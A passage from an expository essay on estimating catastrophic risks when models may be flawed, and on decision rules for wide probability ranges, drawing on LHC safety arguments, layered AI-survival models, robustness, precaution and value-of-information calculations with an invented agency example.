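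- **Model.** In 1954 the American nuclear test Castle Bravo released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7.
- **Calculation.** NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

If T, M and C mean that the theory, model and calculation hold up, then:

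P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

The theory and model need only be accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics is good enough for many problems, but not for the orbits of electrons. If each of the three parts had a 99% chance of being sound, the whole argument would have a 97% chance. In the agency's case, the calculation is a single multiplication that anyone can check, so nearly all the doubt concerns the model.

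### The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues applied their method to particle colliders. Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, began operating in 2008, critics feared that it might create a black hole that would consume the Earth. People had similarly feared that an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

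The main reassurance came from cosmic rays. Particles from space, many with far more energy than a collider can produce, constantly hit the Moon and the stars without destroying them. In 1999 physicists used this argument to estimate that the chance of RHIC producing dangerous strange matter was below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the reasoning. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

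The argument did turn out to have a flaw. In 2005, five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is not enough to show that such events are rare, because nobody would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected calculation put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, so repairing the flaw did not reveal a higher risk. The episode supports the claim that experts overlook flaws in safety arguments, but it is not evidence that disaster is likely when they do.

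In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that black holes produced at the LHC would not be dangerous, each a backup in case the earlier ones failed. First, several physical theories imply that any such black hole would quickly decay. Second, a black hole that didn't decay could be dangerous in a collider but harmless when produced by cosmic rays only if it rapidly lost its electric charge, which is unlikely for a black hole that can't decay. Third, even if both of these arguments fail, such black holes would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

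Ord and colleagues praised this design but concluded that the safety report should not be the final word. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people, so if the acceptable limit were 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster could be at most about one in 6.5 million. Even if only one argument in 10,000 of this quality had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They thought a figure that low needed a substantive argument to justify it, and called for further work by experts from several disciplines. They stressed that the numbers were illustrative.

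Their conclusion depends heavily on P(X | not A), which they admit nobody knows how to estimate. If a proof of safety fails, we are left with whatever probability we would have given without it. Somebody who would have said one in a billion before reading any safety report doesn't need the correction, while somebody who would have said 1% should find it alarming. The formula shows which number the two disagree about, but it can't settle the disagreement. The LHC's later years of safe operation can't settle it either, since they would be likely even if the annual risk were one in a million.

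Some people objected that the same reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, because no one can prove that doing so is completely safe. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a catastrophe, and the two risks cancel out. This reply helps with the pencil case, but it leaves open how plausible a mechanism must be before the correction applies.

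They also apply the correction to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take reported probabilities at face value. The estimate in their example would then be 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million, which is a hundred times the reported figure.

### Could an error mean that the risk is lower?

Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, model error makes a forecast less certain without making the risk any greater, because a mistake can make the forecast too high as well as too low. But when the reported probability is extremely low, practically any value of P(X | not A) will be higher, so allowing for error raises the total probability. For an event reported as almost certain, allowing for error lowers the total.

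Rearranging the formula shows when each happens:

P(X) − P(X | A) = P(not A) × [P(X | not A) − P(X | A)]

The correction raises the forecast if the catastrophe is more likely when the argument is flawed than when it is sound. This is a safe assumption for a forecast of one in a billion, but less safe for one of 3%, the top of the agency's range. The analysts' forecast is too low if they overlooked a route to catastrophe and too high if they overlooked a safeguard.

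### The agency's corrected range

Suppose the agency's analysts put the chance that they have missed a pathway at 0.05 to 0.30. They put the total risk of catastrophe in that case at 0.001 to 0.05. Combining these with the chain's range gives:

Lowest: 0.95 × 0.00005 + 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.0000975, or about 0.0001

Highest: 0.70 × 0.03 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.036

Each line uses a single value for the chance of a missed pathway, because it appears in both terms.

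The lower end nearly doubles, while the upper end rises by only a fifth, so model error matters most to someone who was relying on the low end for reassurance. The top of the range is now about 370 times the bottom instead of 600 times. Allowing for another source of ignorance has narrowed the range in relative terms because even a small chance of a missed pathway keeps the total from being extremely low.

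The chain's best guess is 0.00225, but a 30% chance of a missed pathway with a 5% risk would raise the forecast to about 0.017, more than seven times as high. The two ends of the range don't show how much the best guess can change.

The range of 0.05 to 0.30 is a judgement, but the analysts could base it partly on evidence. They could look at accidents with similar technologies and count how often earlier safety reviews had failed to identify how the accident could happen.

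### Chains and separate routes

Another test is to build a model with a different structure. In a chain, every step has to happen, so the probabilities multiply. If there are several separate routes to disaster, any one of them is enough. With three independent routes, the probability is:

P(X) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

If all three probabilities are 10%, the total is 0.1% for a chain and about 27% for separate routes. In the agency's case, if sabotage is an independent second route with a probability of 0.005, the total is about 0.0072, roughly three times the best guess for the chain. Once the analysts have included sabotage in the model, they can reduce their allowance for missed pathways.

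Multiplying probabilities across many stages can make almost any outcome look improbable. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal cites the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had assumed that Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, which multiplies to about 1.6%. Trump won, and Silver later acknowledged that his reasoning had been wrong. titotal thinks the most likely mistake was ignoring the correlation between stages, since a candidate who survives the early ones has shown strengths that help in the later ones. Silver's use of 50% at every stage suggests that he hadn't considered what surviving the earlier stages would reveal, though one upset can't prove that 2% was too low.

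Some risks don't fit either structure well. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes, which happen all at once, from accumulative ones, which build up gradually. An accumulative catastrophe might have no single step at which containment fails, so a model would need to track damage over time.

### Grossi's criticism of layered models

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* lists four ways humanity could survive AI. AI may never become extremely powerful, either because the science is too hard or because humanity bans the research. If it does become extremely powerful, its goals may prevent it from destroying us, or people may be able to detect and disable any system that would. Humanity is destroyed only if all four of these layers of protection fail. The probability of destruction is the product of the four layers' probabilities of failure,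 each conditional on the earlier layers having failed.

| Chance that each layer works | Chance that humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 6.25% |
| 10% | 66% |

Cappelen and colleagues offer these figures as illustrations. They argue that 90% confidence in each layer is unreasonable because every layer faces serious difficulties. With more moderate figures, they argue, the risk is hard to keep below 5%. For example, someone who thinks there is at most an 80% chance that AI never becomes extremely powerful needs at least 75% confidence in the other two layers combined to keep the risk at or below 5%.

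In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) accepts the formula but argues that the layers may depend on each other in ways that change the numbers we should put into it. People will probably use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseeing AI is aligned, meaning that its goals are compatible with ours. If alignment has failed, this kind of oversight has failed too. Grossi supposes that it makes up half of oversight's 50% chance of success. Losing it leaves oversight with a 25% chance, which raises the risk from 6.25% to 9.4%. If a third type of oversight depends on a research ban, and all three types are equally likely, the risk is 10.4%.

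Cappelen and colleagues had already said that each estimate should assume that the earlier layers failed, so a defender could answer that their 50% accounts for this. Grossi's figures also depend on which possibilities he lists, because he divides probability equally among them, a principle he acknowledges is controversial. His argument is more convincing as a warning that people may write down 50% for a layer without considering what the failure of the others would imply.

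Grossi also questions whether anyone can allow for survival routes that nobody has thought of. Adding a fifth layer for "other" routes, with a 50% chance of working, halves the risk to about 3.1%. If that layer contained four routes, each with a 50% chance, the risk would be about 0.4%. He concludes that there is no sensible basis for assigning the extra layer a probability or even a range. The same objection applies to the agency's allowance for missed pathways. An equal division among unknown possibilities seems unable to justify that allowance, but a record of what past reviews missed could partly support it.

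Finally, Grossi worries that trying to use one layer can weaken another. An attempted ban might cut off funding for AI research without preventing somebody from eventually building a powerful system. Oversight would then be less effective than if nobody had tried the ban. The model's single "no ban" branch covers both a failed attempt and no attempt. Analysts could separate these cases, but each new branch requires more probabilities that are hard to judge.

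Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, suggests using the two approaches to check each other. Any list of routes is probably incomplete, so listing routes to survival gives an upper bound on the risk, and listing routes to disaster gives a lower bound. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. For example, someone who accepted Joe Carlsmith's later estimate of about 10% by 2070 couldn't also give each of the four layers an even chance of failing, because that would cap the risk at 6.25% over the few thousand years that Cappelen and colleagues consider.

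In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that their method gives an upper bound in principle. They doubt that it overstates the risk by much, because they think their list covers most of the plausible ways to survive. The bounds are also only as reliable as the probabilities assigned to the listed routes.

### When agreement between models is evidence

If several models give similar answers, analysts may feel more confident in the result. The biologist Richard Levins proposed a version of this test in 1966. *A crack in the track of the Hubble Constant* (2022) explains that he compared models that share a plausible core but make different simplifying assumptions. If they all give the same result, it probably comes from the core and not from the simplifications. William Wimsatt later strengthened the link between this kind of robustness and reliability. According to Michael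 Weisberg, whose account *Grounds for trust* (2019) summarises, researchers who find a common result should then identify the structure in the models that produces it.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among false models need not be evidence of truth. If we knew that one of the models was true, anything they all agreed on would be true. But if all are false, they may agree because they share a mistake. According to *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024), Weisberg replied that researchers have often already tested the shared modelling framework against observations, so their confidence doesn't depend on agreement alone.

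Agreement among models is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that a risk is above some threshold, and each of three models has a 70% chance of classifying it correctly. All three put the risk above the threshold. If their errors are independent, the probability that they are right is 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³), or 93%. If they share all the assumptions that matter, they count as one model, and the probability is 70%. If we thought these two cases equally likely before seeing the results, it is 76%. A 50% chance of complete overlap therefore removes most of the benefit of having three models.

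Climate models are the best-known real case. Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, considered whether agreement among them makes a prediction likely to be true, significantly increases our confidence in it, or makes the evidence for it more secure. She found that for interesting predictions about future climate, the arguments she examined didn't support any of these conclusions, since the models may share errors. Agreement therefore adds less support than it appears to, though the predictions may still be right.

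*Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (2015) gives a more favourable account, using models of twentieth-century warming. The models share a causal factor, greenhouse gases, while their other parts vary and have independent support. They also reproduce the measured warming. Under these conditions, repeated success can increase confidence in the shared cause. The two views are easier to reconcile than they seem, because researchers can check these models against past warming but usually have no such check for forecasts of unprecedented catastrophes.

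Corey Dethier argues that part of the problem is counting agreement at all. Models that predict 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3 °C of warming all agree that it will exceed 2 °C, and so do models that predict 4, 5 and 6 °C, but the second set supports the claim by a much wider margin. Analysts should therefore compare the models' full results, not just check whether they fall on the same side of a threshold.

Agreement among language models is hard to interpret. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found that the models' average estimate was 10.2%, with the middle 90% of estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas human experts did not converge. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones. But like the four models behind the AIRO forecasts, these models are unlikely to be independent of each other, so it would be a mistake to count them as hundreds of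 separate experts.

The agency could ask a second team to build its own model without seeing the three-step chain. If that model were structured around separate routes and gave a similar answer, the agreement would be some evidence for the answer. But if both teams based their containment figures on the same twenty drills, a fault in the drills would mislead them both. Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team argue that the risk is serious while another tries to assess it objectively, with each criticising the other's work.

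They also suggest testing a model on smaller, more common events. At the agency's best guesses, the chance of a hazard followed by a containment failure within ten years is 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2%. Even at the tops of the ranges, it is only 12%. Two such failures on separate occasions in the first few years would therefore be strong evidence against the model, even if neither escalated.

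## Deciding what to do when the range is wide

With the allowance for missed pathways, the agency's probability of catastrophe runs from about 0.0001 to 0.036. Whether a range that wide is a problem depends on what the agency could do about the risk and how much that would cost.

### The decision threshold

Suppose a safeguard costs c and removes a share r of the risk, and the catastrophe would cost L, all in the same units. If the probability of catastrophe is p, an agency that does nothing has an expected loss of pL. An agency that buys the safeguard pays c and has an expected loss of (1 − r)pL. Buying is better when:

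c + (1 − r)pL < pL

This simplifies to p × r × L > c, so the decision threshold is c / (rL).

In the invented example, the safeguard costs 1 and halves the risk, which makes the threshold 2 / L.

| Cost of the catastrophe | Decision threshold | Where the threshold falls | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.00002 | Below the whole range | Buy the safeguard |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | Inside the range | Not settled |
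| 50 | 0.04 | Above the whole range | Do nothing |

The range of estimates affects the decision only if the catastrophe would cost between about 56 and 20,500. If it would cost more, the agency should buy the safeguard even if its most optimistic analyst is right, and if it would cost less, the agency should do nothing even if its most worried analyst is right.

Somebody still has to put a number on the loss, which for a catastrophe means weighing deaths against money and perhaps deciding how much people not yet born should count. Two officials who accept the same range of probabilities can therefore disagree about whether to act.

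### Five rules for the unsettled case

When the catastrophe would cost 10,000, the better choice depends on where in the range the probability lies. The table gives the expected total cost of each option at the two ends. It also gives the option's largest regret, which is the most it could cost beyond the best option at the same probability. (The bottom of the range is 0.0000975 before rounding.)

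| Option | Expected cost at the bottom | Expected cost at the top | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the safeguard | 1.49 | 181 | 0.51 |
| Do nothing | 0.98 | 360 | 179 |

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing with a credal set instead of one distribution.

| Rule | What it allows | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | The option whose worst expected value is best | Buy |
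| Minimax regret | The option whose largest regret is smallest | Buy |
| Hurwicz rule | The option with the best weighted mix of worst and best expected values | Buy, unless the worst case has a weight below 0.3% |
| Maximality | Any option, unless a single alternative is better on every distribution in the credal set | Either |
| E-admissibility | Any option that is best on at least one distribution in the credal set | Either |

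Let w be the Hurwicz rule's weight on the worst case. Buying saves 179 in the worst case and wastes 0.51 in the best case, so the rule favors buying when 179w > 0.51(1 − w), or when w is above about 0.0029. The top three rules agree because the possible loss from not buying is so much larger than the possible waste from buying.

Maximality and E-admissibility only rule options out, and here they rule out none. The two rules always agree when there are only two options, as *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) points out, but they can differ when there are three. Suppose a cheaper safeguard costs 0.6 and removes 20% of the risk. It is never the best choice, because doing nothing is better at probabilities below 0.0003 and the original safeguard is better above about 0.00013. E-admissibility therefore rules it out, but maximality allows it because neither alternative is better across the whole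 range.

Mogensen finds maximality at least as plausible as its rivals, even though it allows an option that is never best, which looks like a fault. When members of the credal committee disagree about two options, maximality ranks neither above the other, whereas Gamma-maximin always follows the most pessimistic member. Mogensen thinks rationality may permit that much pessimism but surely doesn't require it.

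### Larger and smaller responses

Governments can usually choose how much to do. *Human extinction risk and uncertainty* (Tonn and Stiefel, 2014) sets out six levels of action against the risk of human extinction. The levels range from doing nothing (Level I) to an extreme war footing, with societies organising their economies around reducing the risk (Level VI).

The paper presents patterns that the lower and upper probabilities of extinction might follow over the next 1,000 years. It then assesses which actions humanity could take for various patterns under three views of what we owe to future generations, called "no regrets", "fairness" and "maintain options". On this scheme, the response depends on both the probabilities and the view of what we owe. It also seems useful to consider the pattern over time, since a risk whose upper probability is rising may deserve a stronger response than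 one with the same range today but a falling upper probability.

The agency's choice changes if it can also run an emergency programme that costs 100 and removes 90% of the risk, assuming the catastrophe would still cost 10,000.

| Response | Expected cost at the bottom | Expected cost at the top | Largest regret | Best when the probability is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.98 | 360 | 224 | Below 0.0002 |
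| Safeguard | 1.49 | 181 | 45 | 0.0002 to 0.025 |
| Emergency programme | 100 | 136 | 99 | Above 0.025 |

An agency using gamma-maximin would now choose the emergency programme, while one using minimax regret would still choose the safeguard. Maximality and E-admissibility allow all three options. The safeguard's threshold is close to the bottom of the range and the programme's is close to the top. The case for the safeguard is therefore much more robust, which an agency would miss if it considered only whether to act.

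### Looking for a result that is good enough

Another approach is to decide what outcome would be good enough and choose the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, call this robust satisficing.

The choice depends on the highest expected total cost the agency will accept, which somebody has to set. If the limit is 100, doing nothing meets it at probabilities up to 0.01, and the safeguard meets it up to about 0.02. The emergency programme never meets it, because it costs 100 before any expected loss. The safeguard is therefore the better choice, since it meets the limit over the widest range of probabilities. If the limit is 150, the programme is the better choice, because it meets the limit across the whole range, while the safeguard meets it only up to about 0.03.

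Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, recommend a rule of this kind as part of robust decision making. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) illustrate the procedure in *Tough enough?* with a 2000 study by David Robalino and Robert Lempert that compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two.

Robalino and Lempert built a simulation in which many different energy users respond to these policies. They gave each uncertain input a range and used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 combinations to represent the full set of possibilities. They then identified the five inputs that mattered most to the decision, varied those while holding the others at their averages, and measured each policy's regret in every scenario.

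The combination could do better than the tax alone if energy users had different preferences and the new technologies became more attractive as more people adopted them. The researchers also mapped which policy was better for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that departs from the standard assumptions. The combination was better when both were moderate or large. With such a map, as with the agency's threshold, officials can choose without agreeing on exact figures. Finally, analysts search the full set of possibilities for cases that would overturn the recommendation, and revise the policies if they find any. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes a similar process for flood walls, in which analysts can use early results to develop new wall designs to test.

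Mogensen and Thorstad raise two problems for robust satisficing. One is that choosing the option that works over the widest range requires a way to measure width. Starr's domain criterion, an ancestor of the rule, is to choose the option that is best on the largest share of the possible probabilities. In the agency's original choice between the safeguard and doing nothing, the safeguard is best on 99.7% of the range if intervals of equal width count equally, and on 88% if every doubling of the probability counts equally. Weighting the range in either way looks very much like assigning probabilities to probabilities, which people turned to robust methods to avoid.

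Mogensen and Thorstad suggest answering that a weighting of the distributions in a credal set is not a probability if the evidence supports only the set as a whole. Probabilities apply to a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true, and in that case no single distribution is the correct one. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how convincing this is, partly because researchers in the field often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that a correct value exists. The answer also fails if analysts count possible futures instead of distributions, since exactly one future will happen.

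The agency can sometimes avoid the problem. With a standard of 100, the safeguard is good enough at every probability where doing nothing is good enough, and also at some higher probabilities. It is therefore more robust on any reasonable measure of width.

The other problem is to justify choosing the option that is most often good enough over the one that is most often best. Mogensen and Thorstad answer with a voting analogy, treating each distribution in the credal set as a voter. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a combined tax and subsidy to a tax alone. If the ballot offers two versions of the combination, its supporters may split 30–30, and the tax wins with 40%. Letting people vote for every policy they find acceptable avoids this split. Splitting is a serious risk in policy analysis because analysts can divide almost any policy into slightly different versions.

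This defence works only if the standard stays fixed when the list of options changes. Robust decision making usually measures success by regret, which depends on the list. Adding the emergency programme raised the safeguard's largest regret from 0.51 to 45, although the safeguard itself had not changed. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer an absolute standard, which they also think suits catastrophes better. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if no policy could have prevented it and every policy therefore had zero regret.

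They reach no firm verdict on robust satisficing, because other voting methods may be better still and nobody has yet observed how the rule performs over the very long periods for which its supporters recommend it.

### Turning down a sure gain

Some philosophers think the trouble with all these rules shows that beliefs should be exact. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that a perfectly rational person would always have exact probabilities, because imprecise ones can lead people to refuse free money.

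Suppose someone's probability for a claim runs from 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. The person knows that a bookmaker will offer A and then B, with no new evidence in between. Anyone who accepts both is certain to gain $5.

The expected value of A runs from −$5 to $12.50, and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore allow the person to decline each bet when it comes, and so to end up with nothing. Someone who had an exact probability and maximised expected value would take at least one of the bets, because the two expected values add up to $5 whatever that probability is.

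Elga originally claimed that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities could avoid the problem. Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich disputed this, as did Chandler in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they identified a kind of rule that forbids declining both bets, and that Elga acknowledged the point in an erratum.

Gamma-maximin is one such rule, if the person plans ahead. Someone who has accepted A will also accept B, because the two together guarantee $5, while A alone could have an expected loss of $5. Someone who has declined A will also decline B, because B alone could have an expected loss of $7.50. The first choice is therefore between $5 and nothing, so the person accepts A. But Mogensen notes that Gamma-maximin has problems of its own in sequences of choices, and can even require people to pay to avoid free information.

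In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also defend rules that merely permit declining both bets. The encyclopedia adds that even if no good rule existed, this wouldn't show that the evidence supports exact beliefs.

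Comparing whole plans at the outset removes much of the difficulty. Accepting both bets is better than declining both on every distribution in the credal set, so planning to decline both is impermissible even under maximality. The person then has to stick to the chosen plan, because if they decline A and forget why, declining B will still look permissible. Similarly, when separate government committees judge two measures whose risks offset each other, each committee could reasonably reject its own measure even though adopting both would be sure to help.

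### Remote possibilities and the precautionary principle

One objection to worst-case rules is that they let far-fetched possibilities determine policy. Suppose the catastrophe would cost 50, so that doing nothing is the better choice at every probability in the agency's range. A critic then persuades the analysts to raise the top of the range from 0.036 to 0.05, and they change nothing else in their assessment. Under Gamma-maximin, the agency must now buy the safeguard, because its worst expected cost is 2.25 with the safeguard and 2.50 without it.

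Mogensen and Thorstad similarly object that gamma-maximin and the Hurwicz rule could favor an option because of a tiny advantage in the extreme cases. Suppose two tax policies perform about equally well if markets work perfectly and about equally badly if markets fail completely, but one does much better if markets fail moderately. Either rule could recommend the other policy if it does slightly better at the extremes.

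The precautionary principle is the best-known policy that gives special weight to bad outcomes. In the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, it means that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. As a decision rule, the principle has three parts: a harm to avoid, enough evidence that the harm might happen, and a remedy. The remedy should be proportionate to the threat and not do more damage than it prevents.

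Careful versions of the principle also require the threat to be a realistic possibility. Lawyers and philosophers call this a *de minimis* requirement, from a maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. A greater harm justifies acting on weaker evidence only if the threat passes this test. The threat of widespread illness from 5G phone networks fails, however terrible the illness would be, because it has no credible scientific basis. The collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet passes, although scientists can't say exactly when a collapse would become irreversible.

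The requirement answers the charge of paranoia, but its result depends heavily on where analysts draw the line between realistic and fanciful. To draw it, they can consider whether anyone understands how the harm would happen, whether independent lines of evidence point to it, how far experts agree, and whether anything similar has happened before. The agency's upper figure of 0.036 needs the same scrutiny, because it assumes that five inputs all take their worst values together.

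The philosophers J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson see a further difficulty when the evidence may be unreliable. Suppose a climate model gives a 10% chance that an ice sheet will collapse, and scientists think there is a 60% chance that the model is sound. Multiplying the two gives 6%. The product shrinks as the scientists trust the model less, so doubts about the model would weaken the case for precaution. Carter and Peterson think this is backwards, because when a forecast is unreliable, things may turn out worse than it predicts.

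Doubt about a model can weaken or strengthen the case for precaution. One argument that it weakens the case is that doubt can widen the range of outcomes while making any particular outcome less credible. If a forecast of sea-level rise already includes the worst realistic case, weaker evidence for that case is a reason to take it less seriously. For example, if a model gives a 10% chance of collapse and has a 60% chance of being right, multiplying the two gives 6%. But this leaves out the chance of a collapse if the model is wrong, which the correction for flawed arguments would include. If that chance is 1%, the total is 6.4%. If it is 20%, the total is 14%, which is higher than the model's own figure.

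### When a wide range permits almost anything

Maximality has the opposite fault to worst-case rules. If the credal set is wide enough, it may never rule anything out.

Mogensen's example is a choice between two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for bed nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the foundation achieves the equivalent of saving a young child's life for between $757 and $3,197. The Make-A-Wish Foundation arranges treats for seriously ill children at an average cost of about $7,500 each. On these figures, someone who wants to do as much good as possible would seem to do better by giving to the Against Malaria Foundation.

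Mogensen argues that it isn't, because the effects over centuries could matter far more than the immediate ones. Saving children's lives may raise or lower the size of the future population, and studies disagree about which. A larger population could strain the environment but also produce more inventions. Any of these effects might slightly change the risk of human extinction, and even a tiny change could outweigh the direct benefit of the nets. If the evidence is this unclear, some distributions in the credal set will favour Make-A-Wish, and maximality then permits a donation to either charity.

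He suspects that the same applies to projects intended to reduce the risk of extinction, since there is little evidence about whether they work. This could happen even in the agency's easiest case, where the catastrophe would cost 100,000 and buying the safeguard is better across the whole range, provided that it halves the risk. If the safeguard could instead remove anywhere from −1% to 50% of the risk, because staff might become careless once they rely on it, maximality allows the agency to do nothing, however costly the catastrophe would be.

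Gamma-maximin goes further and rules out the purchase. In the worst case, the safeguard makes a high risk slightly higher, so the agency expects to lose 3,637 instead of 3,600. Under minimax regret, the agency should still buy, because the largest regret is 37 from buying and about 1,800 from doing nothing. So if precautions might backfire, a worst-case rule isn't always the cautious choice.

Mogensen admits that he can't prove that a rational person's probabilities must be so spread out, and he claims only that maximality is too plausible to rule out. He is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are correct, but he doesn't know how to defend them without understating our uncertainty.

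The obvious reply is that the credal set in his example is too wide. A distribution belongs in the set only if the evidence allows it, not merely because somebody can imagine the safeguard backfiring. If past safeguards of the same kind nearly always reduced accidents, the agency could reasonably remove the negative values, and the decision would be easy again. This reply is weaker for effects over centuries, where there is no such record.

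Another reply is to use more of the information in the credal set. *A Note Against the Maximality Rule* gives the example of someone whose probability that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk ranges from 0.45 to 0.65. Suppose the pause would do as much harm if it didn't help as it would do good if it did. Maximality permits either choice because the range includes values on both sides of 0.5, although three-quarters of the range favours a pause. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* explores whether an option could be more or less justified even when the probabilities in the set don't all favour the same choice. Grading options this way seems sensible in the example, but it again raises the question of how to measure shares of a credal set.

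### The case for choosing one number

Many forecasters would avoid all these rules by choosing a single probability and maximising expected value. The philosopher John Broome recommends this for climate policy. Mogensen and Thorstad report that he accepts that the evidence doesn't single out exact probabilities, but thinks expected value theory is so well founded that people should still use it with their best guesses.

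An argument from the statistician Leonard Savage supports him. Anyone who can say how likely each distribution in the credal set is to be correct can average them into one exact probability. Similarly, a commenter on *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?* says that someone who forecasts 10% to 40% should either combine the analysis into one number or explain which conditions lead to each end. With no opinion about those conditions, the commenter would weight the ends equally and use 25%.

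Averaging has several advantages. It always gives an answer, it avoids Elga's problem, and one extreme distribution determines the choice only if the loss there is large enough to justify it. It also works well for the agency when the catastrophe would cost 10,000. An average of the two ends of the range is above the threshold of 0.0002 as long as the top end gets a weight of at least 0.3%. The four means from the agency's Monte Carlo simulations, from 0.0021 to 0.0086, are also far above the threshold, so people who disagree about the weights can still agree to buy the safeguard.

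Defenders of ranges object that the weights are often arbitrary, as they were for the urn. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that indeterminate degrees of belief can be a rational way to represent uncertainty, so people have an alternative to acting on a best guess. The practical worry behind this view, as Mogensen and Thorstad explain, is that a policy that is best on someone's preferred guess could be disastrous in expectation on other probabilities that the evidence allows just as well.

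The objection is much stronger if the catastrophe would cost 500, which makes the threshold 0.004. Leaving aside missed pathways, one of the four simulated means is below that threshold and three are above it. All four fit the same evidence, so an analyst who reported only one would have made the agency's decision by choosing a simulation setting.

Gamma-maximin and minimax regret would both favor buying the safeguard in this case, and so would the Hurwicz rule if the worst case had a weight above 11%. Each rule specifies how cautious to be without the missing evidence. The officials who answer for the agency's decisions should choose that level of caution, unless the decision can wait until they learn more.

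## When it pays to gather more data first

Waiting for better evidence can be weighed like any other option. An agency may learn something that leads it to a better choice, but it has no safeguard while it waits.

### The value of information

The value of information is how much better we expect a decision to turn out if we learn something before making it. To calculate it, an analyst works out the best choice after each possible finding, averages the results by the probabilities of the findings, and subtracts the value of the best choice available without the study:

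Value of information = E[value of the best choice after the finding] − value of the best choice now

Free information can't have negative value for somebody who maximises expected value, because they can ignore it. It has positive value only if some possible finding would change the decision. If the catastrophe would cost 100,000, for example, the safeguard is the better choice across the agency's whole range of probabilities. A study that could only show where in that range the probability lies would have no value for this decision, however much uncertainty it removed.

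### Two cases

Suppose the catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000, the safeguard halves the risk, and the true probability over ten years is either 0.005 or 0.0001. The safeguard saves an expected 25 at the higher probability and 0.5 at the lower. A two-year study would show which probability is right. If an agency waits for the study, the safeguard covers only eight of the ten years, and the expected saving falls by a fifth, to 20 or 0.4.

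In the first case, the safeguard costs 1 and the analysts think there is a 90% chance of the high value:

Act now: 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 0.5 − 1 = 21.55

Wait: 0.9 × (20 − 1) = 17.1

If the study finds the low value, the agency buys nothing, so that outcome adds nothing to the second line.

In the second case, the safeguard costs 10 and the two values are equally likely:

Act now: 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 10 = 2.75

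Wait: 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5

The agency should act now in the first case and wait in the second, because only in the second does the value of the answer outweigh the harm from delay.

| | Cost 1, 90% chance of the high value | Cost 10, even chances |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the answer if it came at once | 0.05 | 4.75 |
| Expected loss from the delay | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Net gain from waiting | −4.45 | 2.25 |

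In the first case, the study can at most prevent the agency from paying 1 for a safeguard that saves 0.5, and there is only a one in ten chance that this will matter.

### What tips the balance

If the analysts are evenly divided, so that the high value has a 50% chance, the agency should buy the safeguard now if it costs less than 5.5, wait for more data if it costs between 5.5 and 20, and not buy it if it costs more than 20. If the high value has a 90% chance, waiting is never the best option, and the agency should buy now at any cost up to 22.55 and otherwise do nothing.

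The chance of the high value is a judgement, so it should have a range too. Waiting is better only if that chance is below about 9% when the safeguard costs 1, or below about 66% when it costs 10. Analysts who could only place the chance between 20% and 80% would agree to buy the cheap safeguard at once, but could still disagree about the expensive one.

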